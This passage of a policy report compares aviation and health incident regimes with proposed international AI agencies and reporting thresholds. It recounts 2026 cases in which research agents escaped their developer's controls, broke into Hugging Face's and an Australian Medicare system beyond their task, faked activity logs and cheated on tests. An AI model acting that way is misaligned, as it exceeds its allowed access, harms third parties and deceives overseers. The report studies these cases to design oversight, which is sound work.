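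Investigators are supposed to read flight recorders without delay. Iran took more than six months, and the pandemic explains only part of the delay, since Iran had nine weeks before travel restrictions began. It also refused Canada's requests for accredited-representative status. Canadian investigators spent six days in Tehran, examined the wreckage there, and attended the reading of the recorders in Paris. But Iran did not let them listen to the cockpit recording, and they saw the draft report only because Ukraine shared it.

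Iran's final report on the downing of PS752 came out in March 2021, two months after the 12-month target. *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021) gives the Canadian safety board's assessment of it. The Iranian investigators concluded that a missile unit with a misaligned radar had mistaken the airliner for a threat, and that its operator had fired without permission. The Canadians found this plausible but noted that Iran had supplied no evidence. Iran's board had also ruled military activity outside the scope of the inquiry, so it did not explain how the radar came to be misaligned or why the operator had no contact with his commanders. None of the report's recommendations dealt with the missile launch.

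Other states may step in when a state opens no inquiry, but not when its inquiry is bad. Iran did investigate, so this rule did not help. Investigators are also required to be independent of the aviation authority. Iran's were not, and no one enforced the requirement. Canada assembled its own team to study intelligence and public sources, but it could not make Iran's officers answer questions.

The legal route has been very slow. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain brought a case before ICAO's governing council in January 2024. The council rejected Iran's objections to its jurisdiction in March 2025, and Iran appealed a month later (International Court of Justice, 2025). The appeal paused the original case, according to the campaign site PS752 Justice. The four countries filed their reply in March 2026 (Global Affairs Canada, 2026). By then, more than six years after the crash, the dispute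 was still about whether the council could hear the case.

PS752 is an extreme case because Iran was investigating an aircraft it had shot down itself. Iran still gave Canada more access than the rules required. The system works much better when the state where the crash happened wants a credible answer. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine handed the inquiry to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens, and Dutch investigators published their findings the following year. Holding a state responsible again took a separate, slower process. ICAO's council found against Russia only in June 2025, and Russia appealed that September, according to the American Society of International Law.

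### What could carry over to AI

National focal points would be the easiest mechanism to copy, but they can only pass on information that reaches them. Health ministries learn of outbreaks because hospitals and laboratories report to them. An Australian focal point for AI would have had nothing to send in July 2026, because nobody in the government knew about the Medicare breach. An American one would have depended on a law requiring OpenAI to report, and California's officials decided that even the Hugging Face breach fell below their state's threshold. Focal points need a competent national authority with its own sources of information, which most countries do not yet have for AI.

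The WHO's power to act on unofficial reports would probably be more useful, because outsiders revealed several of the 2026 incidents. In September, an independent researcher published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted UNCTAD's website, and reporters were the ones who asked the company about it. Under a rule like the WHO's, an international body would have asked the US government about the evidence and expected a first reply within 24 hours.

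That works only if the government can get an answer from the company and the international body knows which government to ask. The WHO writes to the country where people are ill. After an intrusion of unknown origin, like the one at Hugging Face, an AI body would have to ask every developer state at once, which is feasible while there are only a handful of them. The rule on infected travellers requires less. Under a similar rule, Australia could have reported an intrusion by an unidentified foreign agent as soon as it noticed one, and left others to trace it.

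Annex 13 is harder to transfer because it assumes an accident has an identifiable location. A crashed airliner usually lies in one country, with its recorders in the wreckage, so the state in charge also has the evidence. In the Medicare case, the portal was in Australia, but OpenAI presumably held the fullest record of the agent's actions in the United States. If Australia had led the inquiry, it would have had to ask for most of the evidence. If the United States had led, it would have been investigating one of its most valuable companies, a milder version of the conflict of interest in Tehran.

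A sensible compromise would be to let the developer state lead and give affected states the rights of accredited representatives. Those rights would have to be automatic, since Canada's experience shows how little a state can do when its rights depend on the host's permission. With such rights, Australia could have asked when OpenAI first saw signs of the breach and seen the logs behind the answer. If a chatbot with users in 150 countries had a fault, the number of representatives would have to be limited, perhaps by letting states share one.

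To produce the 30-day factual report and the anniversary statements, a government needs only an investigating authority that is independent of both the company and the ministry promoting the industry. Few governments have one for AI, but they could start by giving the job to an existing safety or cybersecurity agency.

A blame-free inquiry assumes that someone else is dealing with blame. In aviation, a safety board can promise to protect an engineer's statement because prosecutors and courts can build their own case from other evidence. The law on who pays for damage by an AI agent is much less settled. If a blame-free safety inquiry were the only inquiry, nobody would be held responsible for the harm, and critics who already think the UN's Scientific Panel was too gentle with OpenAI would have a much stronger case.

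Aviation-style investigation also depends on evidence that survives the accident. Regulators require airlines to fit flight recorders, so investigators know in advance what kinds of data the recorders will contain. OpenAI happened to have transcripts of its agents' work to give to METR and Redwood. Someone running a downloaded model on a private server may keep no logs, and a right to take part in an investigation would not supply them.

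## What incident functions do designs for an international AI agency include?

Most published designs for an international AI agency contain little on incidents. They focus on setting standards, controlling chips or preventing dangerous training. There are three exceptions. Two are proposals for a global AI observatory, a body that gathers and analyses facts, which would collect incidents so that everyone could learn from them. The third is a draft treaty that would require governments to report certain events, mainly because those events are evidence that someone has broken the rules.

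### Agencies that set standards

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides international AI governance into eight functions, from supporting safety research to controlling chips and other inputs. Incident reporting is not one of them. The paper's closest equivalent to an IAEA-style agency is an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Under the mildest form of monitoring, states would report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter agency would check each state's regulations, as ICAO does, and the strictest would send inspectors to large data centres.

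This monitoring would show whether states and companies had followed the rules. It could miss cases where everyone followed the rules and something still went wrong, which would show that a standard is too weak. Ho and colleagues worry that standards would fall behind the technology, and incident reports would be one of the quickest ways to find out where they had. They come closest to proposing incident reporting in their plan for a separate public-private Collaborative, whose own AI systems might help to spot misuse or failures of deployed systems.

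*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. A state would be certified if it adopted and enforced AI regulations that met international standards. Certified states could refuse to import goods made with uncertified states' AI and stop selling those states specialised chips. The plan excludes military and intelligence systems.

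*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, does not mention incidents, but a reporting requirement would be easy to add. The proposed organisation could refuse to certify any state that did not make its developers report incidents. This would put pressure on most countries, but much less on the United States. If the organisation decided that American reporting rules were too weak, for example because California did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach, its members would have to give up products built on American AI. That would probably hurt many of them more than it would hurt the United States.

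*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a later design with a narrower penalty but the same weakness. An International AI Agency would monitor each state's rules for frontier AI, and states without approved rules could not import advanced chips, most of which American companies design. The domestic measures under discussion include reports on how data centres are using their computing power. Such a report might reveal a large training run, but not that an AI agent had broken into a health portal.

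*Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) draws lessons from the IAEA's nuclear safety regulations. Those regulations are a better starting point for incident functions than the IAEA's safeguards.

### Observatories that collect incidents

In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues list an incident database first among six tasks for a body that would resemble the IPCC but work much faster. Each entry would record what the AI system was for, how people used it, what happened, and how the developer had trained and evaluated it. Their example of an incident is an AI system helping someone create a dangerous pathogen. They also hope that standard reports would make governments less likely to misread one another in an AI arms race.

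Another of the observatory's six tasks would be to keep a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, chosen partly by how many person-hours people spend using them. These figures would make the database more useful by providing the kind of denominator that the UN's Scientific Panel lacks when it tries to compare incident counts. However, the register would probably miss the research models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never released them.

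Mulgan and colleagues specify what goes into a report but not who must write it, how soon, or what happens to a company that refuses. This is a serious gap, because usually only the developer has the details of training and evaluation. In July 2026, Hugging Face could have described the intrusion but would have had to leave the fields on training and evaluation blank. They do suggest rewarding whistleblowers, as the US government does, which might bring in some of the information companies withhold.

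Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities such as deception, worked out more of the plumbing. In March 2024 it sent the UN's Advisory Body a response to the interim report, including the line about monitoring risks and reporting incidents. Apollo Research (2024) recommended a UN AI Observatory with a database of harms, incidents and near misses, which would receive information in several ways:

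- companies would report directly;
- national databases would share their entries;
- researchers would report flaws they had found, perhaps for a reward like the bounties that software companies pay;
- whistleblowers would use secure international channels, if governments agreed to them.

In a country without its own database, companies would report to the observatory, which would pass the information on to that country's government. A small state in Australia's position could therefore have learned about a breach like the one at Medicare without its own AI regulator. But Apollo's submission includes no duty to report and no penalty for failing to do so, so OpenAI could still have chosen not to report the breach.

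The observatory would also look for patterns, assess threats and coordinate responses. Apollo gives the example of other regions quickly taking a system off the market after it causes significant harm in one region. In the Hugging Face case, there was no product to withdraw. Apollo calls the observatory's remit "light-touch", which fairly describes a database and a protected channel between national bodies but is less convincing for a product withdrawal, which needs either a regulator's order or the company's agreement. Apollo does not explain whether the observatory would recommend, request or order a withdrawal.

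### Warnings and red notices

An agency could also issue emergency alerts itself. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies, sorted them into seven models, and found relatively few proposals for the model covering stabilisation and emergency response. It listed the nuclear early notification convention and the WHO's emergency declarations as promising examples that writers on AI had not yet taken up.

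Two agencies in Maas and Villalobos's review would send out warnings. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would collect and share information about "rogue" AI systems, develop forensic methods to identify who was responsible for them, and give early notification of emergencies. The forensic work might have identified the intruder at Hugging Face sooner. Maas and Villalobos's account mentions early notification but gives no trigger, deadline or sender. The Advisory Body's list of functions for a possible agency was about as brief.

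Gutierrez, another author in the review, proposes a secretariat that could issue "red notices" about dangerous AI systems, modeled on Interpol's alerts about wanted people. A developer that thought a notice was unjustified could complain to an arbitration board. This protection is sensible because a company could lose its customers within days of a mistaken alert. The secretariat would still need somebody to send it reports, since the notices only carry information from the secretariat to others.

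Maas and Villalobos also describe a proposal for military AI, the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. It draws on a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to keep encounters between their navies from escalating. If an autonomous drone crossed a border or fired on a ship, the agreement would help governments establish whether a person had intended it. Because the aim is to prevent retaliation, a quick explanation that the other side believes is more useful than a thorough one months later.

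Maas and Villalobos doubt whether international bodies could act fast enough once a dangerous AI system is in use. Their doubt applies more to coordinated countermeasures than to warnings, which need only someone to send them and a working contact address for the recipient.

### Reports under a draft superintelligence treaty

The most detailed reporting duties are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. Incident reporting is not the treaty's main purpose. The institute wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe to do so. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition with its own technical staff. Scher and colleagues concede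 that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

The main limits apply to training, which the draft measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, governments must prohibit the training run. The limit is ten times lower for further training of a model that already exists.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government must report the run in advance, with all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on the site must both approve it.
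- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.

These advance reports are more like licence applications than incident reports, but the draft also covers incidents. A government that discovers a training run above the thresholds must tell the technical body and halt the run, which can resume only with that body's approval. Each government must give researchers a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries in restricted fields, such as a much cheaper method of training. Employees, suppliers and others can report violations confidentially, and governments must protect them from retaliation.

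None of these provisions clearly covers an event like the Medicare breach, which did not depend on anyone training a forbidden model at the time. But the treaty would have applied earlier, to the training of the models behind the 2026 incidents. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. OpenAI's research models almost certainly took more, so the coalition would have banned them before there were any agents to escape.

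The technical body can pause a training run if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which is the closest thing to an incident response. OpenAI's agents left each other notes in shared software in May 2026, and behavior like that would be a good reason to pause a run. If a state or company pursued superintelligence anyway, coalition members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

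### The designs compared

| Design | Purpose | Who reports what | Voluntary? | What the body does with a report | After non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Set safety standards and perhaps monitor them | States might report on their own compliance; incidents are not among the functions | Undecided | Compares practice with the standards | Possible loss of access to AI or computing power, or import bans |
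| Trager and colleagues | Certify states' AI regulations | States show that they meet the standards; the summary omits incidents | States choose whether to seek a certificate | Grants or refuses the certificate | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
| Mulgan and colleagues | Supply shared facts about AI | Incidents, but from unspecified reporters | Not specified | Adds it to a standard database for analysis | Not specified |
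| Apollo Research | Coordinate AI testing, research and incident tracking | Companies, national databases, researchers and whistleblowers report harms, incidents and near misses | No duty stated | Looks for patterns, informs governments, coordinates responses | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | Prevent superintelligence | Governments report training runs; researchers report accidental discoveries; insiders report violations | Binding on governments, optional for insiders | Approves or stops training, and checks for violations | Sanctions, then possible disruption of the project |

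None of the proposed bodies that seek reports of ordinary incidents can impose penalties. An agency that could both receive a report of the Medicare breach and act against a company that hid it would have to combine parts of several designs.

The designs also give little detail on what staff should do when a report arrives. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) offers a procedure that an agency could adopt. It uses eight criteria to sort incidents into those that need international coordination (*escalate*), those that call for information-sharing or help (*alert*) and those that need no international response (*discard*). Some events, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over its system, go straight to *escalate* even without confirmed harm.

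Gomez and colleagues applied the procedure to ten cases and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. One of the alerts concerned a fault that exposed the database of a platform for AI agents. The fault had done little damage but could have done a great deal, so other platforms needed to know about it. An observatory with no legal powers could send an alert like that, but for the cases marked escalate it would depend on governments willing to act together.

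### Learning or enforcement

Mulgan and colleagues and Apollo treat incidents mainly as a source of lessons, while Scher and colleagues treat them mainly as signs that someone has broken a rule or is about to. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal first among seven dimensions of a reporting system, ahead of who submits the reports. This order is right because the goal largely determines what a person risks by making a report.

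A company that cares only about money will report an incident when this is true:

cost of reporting < chance of exposure × cost of exposure

"Exposure" here means that the incident comes out after the company has kept quiet. The figures below are hypothetical.

| | Learning scheme | Enforcement scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reporting | $1 million in staff time and embarrassment | $20 million fine for the incident |
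| Cost of exposure | $5 million in lost business | $50 million fine for the incident and the silence |
| Chance of exposure | 10% | 10% |
| Expected cost of silence | $0.5 million | $5 million |

Not reporting costs a company less than reporting in both schemes, so calling a scheme "learning" is not enough to get companies to report. The learning scheme is fairly easy to fix, though. A short standard form and a promise of confidentiality might bring the cost of reporting below half a million dollars. Real companies also have some reasons to report that the formula leaves out, such as useful warnings from competitors in return.

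The enforcement scheme needs bigger changes. The agency could raise the chance of exposing an unreported incident above 40%, raise the fine for not reporting above $200 million, or cut the fine for companies that report to less than $5 million.

Scher and colleagues rely mostly on detecting violations. Their coalition would track chips, monitor how data centres use them, interview researchers and draw on the work of intelligence agencies, so it would not depend on governments to admit violations. This is a reasonable approach to large training runs, which need thousands of expensive chips. It is much harder for outsiders to detect an AI agent's intrusion or trace it to a developer. If an agency fined companies for every intrusion, they would mostly report the ones that were about to become public anyway.

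The draft treaty is weakest on accidental discoveries. A researcher who happens to discover a forbidden training method is supposed to report it to a national agency, which also punishes people for restricted research. The article that creates the agency does not specify how it should treat someone who reports their own discovery. A researcher unsure whether the work had been legal would have a good reason to delete the files and say nothing. A written promise of immunity for prompt reports would help and would place very little burden on the coalition.

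Governments, like companies, must choose whether to report incidents that could count against them. If a certifying body such as the one Trager and colleagues propose counted each state's incidents when deciding on certificates, a state with a diligent reporting scheme would look worse than one with no scheme. That state could lose trade as a result, much as South Africa lost tourists after it reported the Omicron variant. The body would do better to ignore the totals and check whether each state's scheme works. It could ask whether developers have a deadline for reporting, whether the reporting line is staffed, and whether the regulator has ever fined a company for hiding an incident.

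The same system could provide both lessons and enforcement if the agency fined companies for hiding incidents and left the incidents themselves to the courts. A company that reported on time would have to cooperate with the agency but would pay no fine, although victims could still sue it. A company that hid the incident would face a large fine. In the example above, the cost of reporting under the enforcement scheme would fall from $20 million to about $1 million, while the cost of exposure would stay at $50 million. Reporting would then be cheaper than hiding the incident, even with a 10% chance of exposure.

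Some reports would still reveal a deliberate violation, such as a secret training run in a country that had promised to ban such runs, and prompt reporting should not excuse it. The usual answer is to have different people handle incident reports and enforcement, as the IAEA does with safety and safeguards. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a similar division at a 2025 meeting on AI governance, where closed-door sessions dealt separately with enforceable "red lines" for AI and with the institutions needed to prevent and prepare for serious incidents.

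Even with separate safety and enforcement offices, the agency would need a rule for reports that matter to both. If a developer told the safety staff that its agents had reached the internet during a training run, and the run turned out to be above the legal limit, the staff would have to decide whether to tell the inspectors. If the staff always told them, developers would stop reporting incidents, but if they never did, a company could protect itself from the inspectors by reporting to the safety staff first. A workable rule would let inspectors act on anything they found independently, but not use the company's own report against it unless the company had broken the limit on purpose. Inspectors would then need their own sources, and even those would not guarantee enforcement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which discusses a proposal by Robinson for the UN to convene an AI agency by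 2028, notes that international agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons are hard to enforce in times of geopolitical tension, although both have inspectors.

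## Who would have to report, and what would count?

The most workable rule for AI agents would require a developer to report whenever its system gets past someone else's security controls or reaches the internet without permission, even if nobody is harmed. Most existing rules require a report only after serious harm, so they leave out most near misses. The duty should fall on the developer because it is usually the only party that can connect an intrusion to the system behind it. Other AI incidents, such as a fatal mistake by a medical chatbot, would still have to be defined by the harm they cause.

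### Five possible thresholds

Governments could choose among five tests or combine them:

- *Actual harm*: an AI system has caused harm above a set level, such as a death.
- *Potential harm*: an event could plausibly have caused such harm. Perset and Aranda call it a "serious hazard" if it could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.
- *Cross-border effect*: an incident in one state affects people or computers in another.
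- *Loss of control*: an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set, and the developer fails to stop it.
- *State capacity*: the incident stretches or exceeds what government agencies can handle, as the UN's Advisory Body proposed.

Requiring reports only of actual harm leads to the fewest arguments about what might have happened, but the reports arrive after the damage. Requiring reports of potential harm can give earlier warning, but it needs a cut-off because AI agents often break minor rules. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). In 2026, OpenAI searched billions of past agent runs for misbehaviour (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). If one run in a million contained a reportable event, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports.

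Arnold and Llerena would have companies report whatever is most likely to change a government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking ability or a failure of safeguards. This describes well what governments need to know, but "unexpected" would make a poor legal trigger, because a company that expects its agents to cheat could say the cheating was not unexpected. It is easier to check from the logs whether an agent got past a barrier.

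### What existing rules require

The EU imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Another article covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers that sign it will meet the second duty. In the United States, the main example is *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. The OECD cannot require reports, but it has published a common form, described in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025).

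| Rules | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Are near misses covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for grave disruption of infrastructure | No |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | Serious incident involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Only as background to a serious incident |
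| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | One of four "critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Only some cases of deception by a model |
| OECD framework | Anyone | Any incident or hazard | None | Yes |

Under the EU code, a company's reporting deadline runs from when it learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in an incident. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadline is shorter for a breach than for a death, which makes sense for a warning system because the breach may still be spreading. The first report can be incomplete as long as the company says what it does not know. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within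 60 days of resolving the incident.

California's SB 53 is much narrower. Developers have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU code would require a report of the same theft within five days. SB 53's category for catastrophic harm starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

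The remaining category in SB 53 applies, even without harm, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July 2026, thought the Hugging Face breach might meet the first two conditions but that the last would be hard to meet. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, METR later reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the deception much easier to show. But METR published on 26 August, after a California official had testified on 10 August that the breach fell below the threshold.

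This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection, that the law makes the duty to report depend on facts that often emerge only after someone has reported and investigated the incident. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so their laws have the same weakness.

The OECD framework provides a standard form for reporting incidents. Perset and colleagues took 88 possible fields from four existing systems, including two incident databases and a portal for product recalls, and cut them to 29, of which seven are mandatory. The European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance on Article 73 that it would seek to align with the framework wherever possible. An international body could adopt the form quickly, but would still have to decide when a company must fill it in, because the framework sets no threshold.

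An international body would also need to define "incident" on its reporting form. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, while the OECD counts them as hazards. Two countries using different definitions could publish very different totals for the same events. A checkbox for whether harm occurred would avoid most of this confusion.

### Two breaches, four thresholds

Neither the Hugging Face breach nor the Medicare breach is likely to meet the state-capacity test. The table applies the other four tests to both breaches, using the OECD's standard of seriousness for actual and potential harm. "Yes" means that a rule based on that test would have required a report to an international body. OpenAI had the necessary facts no later than the date shown.

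| Threshold | Hugging Face breach | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Serious actual harm | Probably, from 20 July | Probably not |
| Serious potential harm | Yes, from 6 July | Yes, from 12 August |
| Cross-border effect | Probably not | Yes, from 12 August |
| Loss of control | Yes, from 6 July | Unclear |

Axios reported that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. This substantially damaged the company's security, but nobody was injured and the public models were intact, so lawyers could dispute whether the harm was "serious". The Medicare agent did less. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or passwords.

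The harm test would therefore probably have excluded the case that caused more diplomatic trouble. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the Medicare breach in a speech at the UN and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

**Potential harm.** By 6 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in shared internal software, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Agents able to do that could plausibly cause serious harm if they got out. A five-day deadline would have required a report by 11 July, before the week in which Hugging Face noticed the intruder. California's fifteen-day deadline would have fallen on 21 July, when the breach was already public. An outside reader of an early report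 could have asked whether the agents had other ways out, though the report might not have prevented anything, because OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and would presumably have said so.

The Medicare agent could run commands on a public health insurer's server without a password. A different agent, or the same one given a different task, could plausibly have done far more damage with that access.

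**Cross-border effect.** OpenAI is based in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York, according to KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026). The Hugging Face breach would therefore meet a cross-border test only if the effect on the company's foreign users counted. However, nobody knew that the attacker was American until OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so a cross-border rule should treat an intruder as foreign until its origin is known. The Medicare breach meets the test easily, since an American company's agent entered an Australian government system.

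The Hugging Face breach meets the test for loss of control because OpenAI has acknowledged that its models circumvented the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The Medicare case depends on the definition. The agent was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal. Nobody had told it to do this, and nobody tried to stop it because OpenAI did not notice. This counts as loss of control only if the definition includes misconduct that goes unnoticed.

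Only the potential-harm test clearly covers both breaches, and it is also the vaguest of the four. OpenAI's suggestion for California is more concrete. It wants the law to cover "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would cover both breaches, but it might not cover what agents do inside their developer's own network, which is where the Hugging Face breach began and where OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored secrets. GovAI recommends making developers report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

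An international rule could combine these ideas by sorting reports according to urgency:

- *Within five days*: an AI system gets past another organisation's security controls, reaches the internet without permission, or causes a serious incident that may affect another state.
- *Every three months*: an AI system gets past one of its developer's own barriers but goes no further.

SB 53 already requires large developers to send California a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, so the less urgent reports could follow the same schedule. Under the five-day rule, OpenAI would have had to report in early June, more than a month before the Hugging Face breach, because its staff had seen cases of forbidden internet access in late May. Those staff would have had to recognise that what they had seen was reportable, which is more likely with a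 specific trigger like "reached the internet" than with a phrase like "serious hazard".

### Who knows what, and when

News of the Medicare breach took about 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. Documents that the government tabled in parliament, which Information Age summarises, show where the time went:

| Dates in 2026 | Days | What caused the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not recorded the breach |
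| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI had recorded it but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The news was moving through the Australian government |

A five-day deadline would have cut at least 24 days from the 29-day middle period. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't found. A reporting duty therefore needs to include a duty to look for incidents. The EU code has a version of this, under which developers review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs that their models were involved. Under a rule like that, Hugging Face's public announcement should have prompted OpenAI to check its own logs immediately.

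**Companies** usually have the best evidence of what their systems did, though they may know little about the resulting damage. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the parties to an agreement to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, although it is unclear how they use it. Such an agreement may help developers fix a shared flaw, but it doesn't help a health ministry unless somebody passes the warning on.

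**Developer states** can compel companies to report incidents, but know little about them until the companies do. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and California's SB 53 lets state officials share incident reports only with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, not with foreign governments or international bodies. A developer state also has a reason to protect its companies, so it should not be able to decide alone whether a report goes abroad.

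**Affected states** may not notice an intrusion or be able to trace it, as the two breaches showed, but they can still help check the company's account. Hollingworth reports possible breaches of three other Australian government systems, which only the agencies that run those systems can fully examine.

**Outside researchers** can find incidents that neither side has disclosed, as Rowan Howard-Jones did with the UNCTAD website, but often only months later. Researchers hired by a developer to test its models may see problems much sooner, but they risk losing the work if they report them. SB 53 does not protect these researchers from retaliation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law lets any member of the public report an incident, but it requires officials to review only developers' reports.

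The best arrangement would put the main duty to report on companies and give everyone else a way to report. A treaty binds governments, so each developer state would pass a law requiring its companies to report to a national focal point and send a short notice to the international body at the same time. The notice would keep a government from withholding the news. The US government might object to an American company telling a foreign body about a weakness in an American network, so the notice could leave that out and give only the date, the type of system, the countries affected and whether the incident was over. Affected states and researchers could also report to the body, and its staff would ask the developer state about any claim that seemed credible.

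### What to ask of states without a frontier developer

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence found that 118 countries were in none of the AI initiatives it examined. Of these, 48 are in Africa, 44 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. States like these would join mainly to receive warnings, and a universal body should not ask much of them in return. They would need to keep a working contact point, pass warnings to the hospital, bank or ministry at risk, report serious AI incidents they discover, and preserve the evidence. They would not need their own AI regulator.

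Even a contact point can be expensive. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, or five or six after allowing for holidays and sickness. Few small states would pay for that to receive a handful of AI warnings a year. Small states could instead give the job to an existing duty desk, such as a national cybersecurity team, or share a desk with their neighbours.

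Companies need to know where to send an incident report, even when the receiving agency has enough staff to handle it. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had a cybersecurity centre that operated around the clock. But OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The email then took more than a week to reach the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. A published list of focal points would have cost little and could have removed most of that delay.

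Focal points also need the legal authority to send a notice abroad without waiting for a minister's approval, and to obtain reports from other regulators. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the Commission has proposed that operators in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act. They would report other incidents under their sector's rules. A focal point that heard only from the AI regulator could therefore miss an AI failure that shut down a power grid.

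In a developer state, the focal point also needs the power to make companies report. In the United States, this probably requires a federal law. California's SB 53 would make the move to a federal law easier because it allows the state to accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict. A company could then file one report instead of two.

### If a developer state stays out

If the United States or China refused to join, the body would lose the government best placed to make that country's AI companies report. Members could recover some of that power by requiring reports from any company that sells AI services in their markets. The EU has enough customers to do this, and OpenAI notified it of the Hugging Face breach even though both companies are American. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act also allows the EU to share confidential information with countries that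 sign an agreement to protect it. An international body would probably need a separate arrangement to receive that information. Smaller markets have much less influence, and a company that sells mainly at home could ignore them.

The body should accept reports from non-members, since it has no good reason to turn away news of an intrusion in progress. It should also send non-members urgent warnings. Withholding a warning about an attack on hospitals would punish patients for their government's decision not to join, and an intruder could use the hospitals' computers to attack members. But the body could reserve its pooled reports and technical lessons for members, much as the IAEA does with its trafficking database. This would give most states a reason to join, though it would matter least to the United States, whose companies already hold much of the evidence that would be in the pool.

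## What powers would a body need to check and investigate a report?

To check an AI incident report, a body would need the right to have records preserved, to read them, to question staff and to test the model involved. No international body has any of these rights over an AI developer. In the United States, developers can refuse outside investigators at nearly every step. The European Union can demand documents and access to models, but it has only just begun to use those powers.

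### The steps of an investigation

What investigators can learn about an incident depends on their access to the AI system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With *white-box* access, investigators have the model's weights and training data. With *grey-box* access, they have logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but not the model itself. With *black-box* access, they see only inputs and outputs. Developers have white-box access, companies that use someone else's model usually have grey-box access, and an outside regulator usually starts with black-box access.

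Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with a hypothetical AI assistant that steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can trace the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The regulator can show that the assistant misbehaved but not why, and then discovers that the developer has already updated the model.

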